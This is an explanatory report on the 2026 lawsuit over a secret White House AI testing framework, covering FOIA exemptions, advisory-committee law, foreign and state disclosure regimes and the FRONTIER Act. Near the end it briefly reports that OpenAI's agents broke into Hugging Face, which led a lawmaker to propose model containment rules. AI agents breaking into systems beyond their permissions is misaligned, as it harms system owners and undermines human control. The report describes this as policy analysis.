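By 15 September OSTP had released its 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that she expected the two sides to agree on a production schedule "very soon". In a joint report to the court that day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms that companies received for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. It dropped the criteria for choosing partners, so it may not learn them unless they are in the framework.

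ONCD answered for all four bodies on 30 October and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. But an agency that agrees to process a narrower request can still withhold records where the law allows it, so the refusal is weak evidence of bad faith.

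### What the index reveals

Protect Democracy posted the letter and its Vaughn index. The fullest account of them is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) gives the same totals, 30 records and 60 pages, but both sites took them from the letter.

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
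|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first entry confirms that a document existed before the August deadline and gives its title and its length of seven pages. That is short for a procedure that involves several agencies and companies. It fits the complaints that the framework leaves important terms undefined, although a short document can still be precise.

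Bot Mutiny describes the messages as emails, and one Commerce Department letter, that told developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The first is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the next day. The index supports Sam Altman's statement to staff at the time that the government would approve customers one by one.

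The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national-security purposes. Developers therefore seem to have proposed customers, and officials wrote back with the names they had cleared. The index does not show whether officials rejected anyone. The number of messages is also a poor guide to the number of partners, since one email could clear a single bank or a hundred. The Commerce letter may be the 26 June letter that let listed organisations use Mythos 5, though Bot Mutiny does not give its date.

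The government pointed only to the draft order when asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft is dated the Sunday after Trump cancelled the signing ceremony and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. If the search was thorough, these four bodies hold no separate memo explaining why the framework is lawful. A voluntary scheme may not need one, since officials can generally ask companies for help without a statute. But Protect Democracy had asked for the legal basis because it doubted that any statute authorised the government's role in deciding who gets access to models.

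The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or another agency may hold any terms that exist. CISA, for example, helps run the review but is not a defendant.

### How a judge would test the refusal

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none is known from the rest of the month. In a FOIA case the government usually defends a refusal with sworn declarations that explain the index in more detail. The judge can also read the records in private, as Judge Seeborg did with the charter for software flaws, and this would be quick because the framework is seven pages long.

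The government needs only one valid ground for each passage it withholds, so to get the whole framework, Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three grounds claimed for it. But the agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked them to say how much of each document was exempt and where the exempt parts were. ONCD answered that it could separate nothing in any of the 30 records.

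Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds a record, unless another law prohibits release. ONCD says in its FOIA officer's report that its response letters confirm it has considered foreseeable harm. A judge would want to know what harm releasing each passage could cause. Releasing a sentence that repeats the 30-day limit from the published order seems unlikely to cause harm.

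### Exemption 1: national security

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules. The official who classifies a record must be able to describe the damage its release could do. The order forbids classifying information to hide violations of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

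The White House official's remark to Axios on 3 August complicates the government's case because it implied that the framework was unclassified. Either the official was mistaken or speaking loosely about other material, or someone classified the framework after that date. Agencies may classify information late, but the rules are stricter once they have received a FOIA request for it. They can then classify it only if it has not been released to the public under proper authority, they consider each document separately, and the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official takes part in the decision or directs it.

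Protect Democracy's request arrived four days after the official's remark. Whether this ground succeeds could therefore depend on when the classification happened and who was responsible for it, neither of which is public.

The briefing on 4 August creates a second problem. If the framework was already classified, everyone who read it needed a security clearance, and nobody has reported that the guests were checked for one. If it was not yet classified, staff from several competing companies had read it before officials decided that disclosure was dangerous. The emails also make it unclear whether the framework was already classified, because officials can't send classified information to a company through ordinary email.

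Bot Mutiny quotes the letter as saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Executive Order 13526 has three levels of classification, for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage", "serious damage" or "damage". The letter's phrase matches none of them exactly. This may be careless drafting, but a sworn declaration would normally have to state the level.

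The government's best reply is that a private briefing is not a release to the public, and that an anonymous remark to a reporter is not an official disclosure. Judges also tend to defer to officials about what would help an enemy. FOIA Advisor, a website that follows FOIA cases, summarises one in which a court let BIS withhold proposals to restrict exports to particular foreign companies. The agency had explained specifically how disclosure would reveal the methods and priorities of export enforcement and the targets of American intelligence. The government could make a similar argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners, since a list would show hackers where to look for a powerful model.

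According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. That argument would be harder to make for an application procedure. Protect Democracy had already excluded the classified tests from its request. If the framework describes some of them anyway, officials could black out those paragraphs.

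### Exemption 3: the 2015 cyber-security act

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to warn officials and one another about attacks. The act requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" that someone shares with the government under it. An indicator is information that describes an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a computer sending out malicious code. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat.

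The framework fits the act poorly because officials wrote it and showed it to companies, whereas the act protects what companies tell officials. The customer lists did come from companies, but the name of a bank that wants to use GPT-5.6 does not describe an attack. The government could argue that giving defenders early access is a defensive measure, because they use the model to find and repair flaws, and that a document explaining how they get access describes that measure. That would be a very broad reading of the act, and courts read FOIA's exemptions narrowly.

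The act may also have expired before ONCD wrote its letter. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a further extension to 11 December, but the House's spending bill did not include one. An expiry would probably make little difference here, because the act's protections continue for information obtained under it before it ends, and all 30 records are dated 17 September or earlier. It would matter more to companies deciding whether to report new flaws to GOLD EAGLE.

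If a judge accepted this ground, the government could withhold even the harmless parts of the framework from Protect Democracy. The court in the BIS case took the view that "segregation is not required for records properly withheld under exemption 3", according to FOIA Advisor. Other judges might disagree, but the chance of withholding everything helps explain why the government would cite a statute that fits the framework so badly.

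### Exemption 4: the customer lists

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside parties. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government on a promise of privacy. OpenAI's list of customers for an unreleased product is a good example, because a rival could use it to approach the same buyers.

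A company's information can stay protected after an official copies it into an email, so the exemption can still cover messages the government wrote. The official's own decision is harder to protect. Suppose a developer submitted 40 names and officials cleared 30. The 40 names are the developer's information, but the rejection of ten of them is the government's, and the public has a strong interest in knowing whether it was fair. Protect Democracy faces a difficulty here, because officials could hardly release the decision with the names attached without revealing part of the developer's list.

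They could still black out the names and release the rest of each message. Readers would learn when officials approved partners, whether they gave reasons and what conditions they set. Some names may not need protection if the developer or customer has already announced the arrangement, as Anthropic did with several of its Mythos partners in April.

The government does not claim this exemption for the framework, which suggests that it found no company secrets there to protect.

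### Exemption 5 and working law

Exemption 5 lets the government withhold communications within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. The government cites three privileges under it. The deliberative-process privilege protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, and the presidential-communications privilege covers advice to the president and his close advisers.

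The deliberative-process privilege does not cover what lawyers call an agency's "working law", the policy it actually applies. The Supreme Court set out this limit in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), which Judge Seeborg quoted. The retailer Sears wanted memos from the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who decides whether to prosecute complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions. A memo telling staff not to bring a case ended the matter, so the Court treated it as a final decision that the public could see. A memo telling staff to go ahead only began a case that the board would decide later, so the agency could withhold it. The Court reasoned that the public gains little from advice an agency never adopted, but needs to know the policy it applies.

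The framework looks like working law. A White House official called it complete, ONCD presented it to companies, and OpenAI put Astra through the review a few weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny, the index labels the executive order a draft but does not label the framework that way.

The government could answer that the text was still changing. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called it the "current draft" on the day of the briefing, and Mitchell reported that defenders of the secrecy had said the document was evolving. But agencies revise many policies they already apply. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency treats a document as its settled view, not whether another version might follow. The government won that case because the withheld papers were staff drafts that senior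 officials had neither approved nor sent to the Environmental Protection Agency, which was waiting for their opinion. Here, officials would have to explain why they were using a framework they had not settled on.

Showing the text to companies also weakens the claim that it is internal. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to papers that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department about water rights, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. The framework itself is a government document, so that ruling does not settle whether it is exempt. The ruling would apply more directly to the edits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly sent back in July.

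The presidential-communications privilege is the government's strongest argument, because it can protect an entire document, even a final one. The privilege can cover the president's communications even when an agency holds the copy, so Hammond's statement to Mitchell that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege" is too simple.

The administration has also used this privilege in other cases. In November it cited the privilege to withhold the legal analysis that let Trump accept a jet from Qatar, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The same article describes a lawsuit over a legal memo on military strikes against boats, in which a judge rejected the deliberative-process and attorney-client privilege claims in the autumn but was still considering the presidential one.

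But officials wrote the framework to tell developers what to do, so it doesn't seem to be advice to the president. In 2013 a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The White House had distributed the directive well beyond the president's close advisers as a policy to follow, and the judge refused to let the privilege protect what amounted to secret law. Her decision does not bind other judges, but the White House showed the AI framework even more widely, to people outside the government.

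Withholding the draft executive order is much easier for the government to defend. The draft came before the president's decision and contains legal discussion, so all three privileges plausibly apply. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion about FBI access to phone records, holding that legal advice becomes an agency's working law only if the agency adopts it as its own policy.

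Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes a similar refusal. President Biden had ordered a legal analysis of whether creating a digital dollar would need a new law, and the Justice Department withheld it as internal legal advice. The resulting lawsuit was dismissed. The public might therefore read the framework but never learn what the government's lawyers thought of it.

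### Notice and comment

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. ONCD did so in March 2026 for its rule on handling records requests, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). It is not known to have invited public comments on the AI framework.

It probably didn't have to. The duty applies to rules that bind people, but not to statements of policy, rules about an agency's own procedure, or matters involving military or foreign affairs. The order calls the framework voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

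A challenger would reply that courts look at how a policy works in practice. Mondaq's legal analysis *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns that taking part may be close to mandatory because a developer that declines risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Jeffrey Kessler's remark about the government's "tools" for limiting models suggests the same. But a general fear of consequences is weak evidence that a policy is binding. A developer would have a better case if officials restricted its model and cited its refusal to join the review as the reason.

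FOIA separately requires agencies to publish their general policies and procedures in the Federal Register, even when nobody has requested them. Agencies can't penalise someone for failing to follow an unpublished one unless that person had actual and timely notice of its terms. A start-up that was not invited in August could use this as a defence, but OpenAI probably could not, because it has almost certainly read the framework. The same nine exemptions apply to this duty, so the start-up's defence would fail if the government's grounds for secrecy succeeded.

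### Advisory committees and Project Meridian

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits private advice to the government. When officials seeking collective advice set up or use a group that includes outsiders, the group must have a balanced membership, announce its meetings, generally open them to the public and make its papers available. Congress wanted to stop industries from shaping policy through committees that nobody else could see.

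The act probably does not cover the briefing of 4 August, because officials were there mainly to tell the companies about a finished document. It is more likely to cover the July edits. If the three companies sent them jointly, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported, officials received something like a group recommendation. But courts usually look for an organised body with a fixed membership and a defined task, and three companies that comment once on a draft may not qualify. If each company wrote separately, the act is even less likely to apply, since officials can ask any number of people for individual advice.

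Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, looks much more like a committee. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, commissioned it on 30 September and named Elon Musk, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). It has a full board, which the Pentagon says first met on 1 October. The project must deliver recommendations by 28 January 2027. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, alleging that the Pentagon had ignored the act's requirements on open meetings, records and membership.

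On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's emails, texts, drafts and meeting notes. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that the Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but she considered this a request to be trusted without verification. She was particularly concerned about records held by MITRE, the non-profit contractor leading the work, because the court had not seen its retention policies. RadarOnline's *Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Secretive Warfare Committee Under Fire* (2026) notes that she did not find that the Pentagon had broken the law or decide whether the groups could see the records.

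A similar order could help anyone investigating the AI framework, because the companies may hold the best evidence of what they asked for in July, and FOIA does not cover a private company's own files. But Protect Democracy's complaint contains only FOIA claims, so its case will not settle whether officials were using the three companies as an advisory committee.

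## Public rules with confidential data: other governments and proposed US law

Protect Democracy's lawsuit can at most force the release of the current framework and some related records, and the government could still keep the next version secret. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states instead publish the rules that developers must follow and keep much of the companies' data confidential, roughly as the White House did in 2017 with its charter for software flaws.

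| System | The rule | The test | Data and results | The participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of August 2026 | Withheld | Classified | Confidential | Withheld, though some developers have come forward |
| European Union | Public law and code of practice | Mostly chosen by developers; officials can run their own | Full reports to officials, some summaries public | Public list of companies that signed the code |
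| California and New York | Public laws | Chosen by developers, who describe their approach publicly | Reports public with redactions; incident reports to officials | Apparent from companies' own publications; New York also registers large developers |
| United Kingdom | No binding rule; public outline of how testers work | Largely secret | Selected findings public | Named in some findings |
| China | Public regulations, alongside private instructions on chips | Public pass marks; developers hold the questions | Mostly to officials | Public register of approved services |
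| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Public law and regulations | Proposed by private verifiers, whom officials license | Reports public with redactions; incident reports to officials | Public register of large developers |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and applies to foreign developers that sell them in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the computers that hold them. The act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of a model that passes this threshold has two weeks to tell the European Commission, and can argue that the model doesn't pose serious risks.

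The act gives little detail on what counts as good security. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to state which kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including criminals and their own staff. An appendix lists suitable measures, such as encrypting model weights whenever they move between machines and running background checks on anyone who could access them. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

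Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally before the model goes on sale. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the signatories' defences. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

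The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, two days before the White House briefing, and that month it requested information on developers' security practices. A formal request under the act must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must provide, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. Officials must keep the trade secrets in the reply confidential, but a rival or a researcher can read the law to see what the Commission can ask for.

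The list of signatories is also public, so outsiders know that Meta refused to sign the code and that xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers still had privileged access when experts drafted the code. About 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts, but developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, argued in 2025 that industry had used this access to weaken the text. Anyone could test that complaint by comparing the published drafts, whereas people outside government and the companies can't examine the edits that three AI companies reportedly sent the White House in July 2026.

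### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the time they release the model.

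A company can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury. Large developers also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents. The August framework reportedly has no process for telling the public about incidents that involve unreleased models, so even a yearly summary would give the public more information.

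New York's RAISE Act follows much the same plan but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state. Its main provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to a proposed federal law, groups all three as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

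### The United Kingdom

In a February 2024 outline of its approach, UK AISI said it would keep the details of its tests confidential to stop people from manipulating the results. It planned to publish selected findings without proprietary or security-sensitive material.

It has since become more open about which models it tests. In its first published results, in May 2024, the institute identified five models only by colour names, so readers learned that some could do simple hacking tasks but not which ones. By 2026 it was publishing figures for named models. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so outsiders can check part of the method without seeing the secret tasks.

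The British government published broad, non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Neither these memoranda nor the American announcement of August 2024 sets out the practical terms for giving testers access to an unreleased model.

Britain's system is the most similar to the American review among the foreign systems in the table, since both are voluntary and use secret tests. But the British institute publishes findings. These may come later now that the White House wants American agencies to test models first.

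### China's public rules and private instructions

China published its main rules for generative AI in July 2023, after inviting comments on a draft. Companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC publishes the names of registered services and had approved 302 by the end of 2024.

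The pass marks are also public. In a technical document of February 2024, China's cyber-security standards committee told developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a harmless set. The document shows that a government can publish a pass mark without publishing the questions, though it is a poor guide to publishing a hacking test because much of it concerns political and illegal content.

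Chinese officials also give technology companies unpublished instructions. On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

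Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that he was disappointed, which supports the general account but not the exact wording of the instructions. The instructions concerned which chips companies could buy, so they are evidence that China uses private instructions in technology policy, but not that it secretly reviews models. Like Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, they let officials change a company's plans quickly without defending a written rule in public.

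### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September has a public text, unlike the framework. Its promises include outside audits and oversight by a board committee, and anyone can ask whether a signatory has kept them, as with the voluntary commitments of 2023.

A one-page document has little room to say what an auditor should check, so the quality of an audit will be harder to judge. Nobody has reported a requirement to publish the auditors' findings.

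### What the FRONTIER Act would disclose

The most detailed federal alternative is the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed regulations after inviting public comment.

The bill uses California's computing threshold and sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

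| Disclosure | Who makes it | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | The text, with redactions | An unredacted copy |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | The report by the day of release, with redactions | An unredacted copy |
| Yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework | Large developers | A summary and redacted report | The report, though the bill is unclear about redactions |
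| Verifier's assessment, at least every six months | Very large developers | A summary and redacted report | The full report |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No individual reports | A confidential report within 72 hours |
| Risks from models used internally | Large developers | No separate report | A confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Registration | Large developers | The company's name on a list | Ownership and contact details |

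Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, and not on start-ups. That is true of the heaviest duties, but a start-up that managed to train a model above the threshold would still have to publish a report on it and disclose incidents to officials. The start-up could learn about these duties by reading the bill.

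One exception would suit trusted-partner schemes. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could give its report to the under secretary and delay publication until it releases the model on ordinary terms. The public report on a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to partners, might therefore never appear.

The bill would also let a company restrict its auditors' note-taking and copying, much as officials in August stopped attendees from photographing the framework. But the auditors would be able to see everything they reasonably needed, and the company would have to publish a version of their report.

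The bill would not require the government to publish the August framework. It does not mention the June order, and it would not create or end government testing before release. The NSA could therefore keep testing models under an unpublished procedure while developers followed a public one.

### A June-style shutdown under the bill

The bill would have a clearer effect on orders to take models offline. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He could issue a provisional order immediately if the danger left no time for notice. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and he could renew it only on fresh findings.

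If Lutnick had used this power against Anthropic on 12 June, he would have had to describe the danger, state the preliminary basis for the order and set out the conditions for lifting it. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. It could have seen the information he relied on and got a decision within 30 days of its request. Without a final order, the restriction would have expired by 27 July.

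The public would have learned less, because the secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. The text of the ban could have stayed private until he lifted it on 30 June, when he would have had to publish his reasons, with redactions. Before then, the courts could have heard only constitutional challenges, because the bill bars all other challenges to a provisional order until a final one exists.

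The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence services might use Anthropic's models. Commerce could argue that this is a different kind of risk and keep using export-control letters.

### Where the bill stands

By early September the bill had six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House had referred it to two committees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee to amend the bill in September to add rules on keeping models contained, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in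 November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Neither the hearing nor the vote is known to have happened by early December.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version, in which the main change concerns preemption. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewritten version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one.

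It may be hard to decide which laws those are. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is longer than the bill's 72 hours, but a state with a longer deadline could still require reports on less serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would make that judgement.

Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November, so people who want to comment have only a summary, a little like the companies that weren't invited in August. But the wording will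 become public once she introduces the bill.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass the revised bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill will therefore need some Republican support, which makes Obernolte's absence important.

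In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary incident reports, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand the August framework without passing a law, though the White House might resist.

### Keeping a public rule up to date

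Andrew Freedman, the head of the non-profit Fathom, argued when the bill appeared that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Fathom (2026) praised the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods instead of writing one test into law. Fathom developed this model and campaigns for it, so its praise is unsurprising, but the problem is real because a test that takes Congress a year to approve could be useless by the time it becomes law.

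The bill requires the under secretary to review the minimum standards for companies' frameworks every year and to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. Officials can raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. The European Commission can change its own threshold in either direction and can also designate a model that falls below it.

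California's technology department has to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. China turned its 2024 testing document into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. UK AISI can change its tests at any time, so developers have no fixed rule to plan around.

The same worry about speed appears in the debate over state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year federal block on these laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Keith attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The block in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to it. Matt Schruers,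 who runs a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state requirements are particularly costly for small businesses.

### Companies that do the minimum

A developer can satisfy a published rule without making its models much safer. Under SB 53, companies write their own frameworks and face penalties for breaking them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise as little as the law allows. The company could set its threshold for a dangerous model so high that none of its models reaches it. Publication helps because critics can compare that threshold with those of other companies, but embarrassment may not be enough to make the company lower it.

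The FRONTIER Act goes further, since officials would set minimum requirements and verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions work. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that. Very large developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers, so lenient verifiers might attract more customers.

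The bill's drafters anticipated this problem and included rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out not to be safe enough, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, and losing a licence after a disaster comes too late to prevent it. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

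The European Commission can test a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain keeps its test tasks secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but UK AISI can't punish a company that ignores the findings. China publishes its pass marks, which encourages developers to train for the test, but the Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials also questioned models directly before approving them.

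### Protecting security measures

A company that described its defences in full would help thieves. The European code avoids this by staying general. Someone who reads in its appendix that weights should be encrypted still doesn't have the key. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a cryptographic system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

The American laws let companies redact sensitive details, but differ in how officials can check the redactions. A Californian developer must explain them and keep the original, but need not routinely send officials the full text. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to give the under secretary an unredacted copy of its framework and its reports on new models. Officials could then find hidden weaknesses more easily, but holding several companies' security details in one government office would make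 that office an obvious target for spies.

The bill would also exempt verifiers' assessments held by the government from FOIA, so a group like Protect Democracy could not sue for the full versions. The exemption doesn't cover incident reports, so the government would have to justify withholding those under FOIA's ordinary exemptions or other laws.

The attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could ask the under secretary to review an overbroad redaction in a verifier's report. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide. A journalist who suspected that a company had redacted too much would have to persuade one of those attorneys general to request a review.
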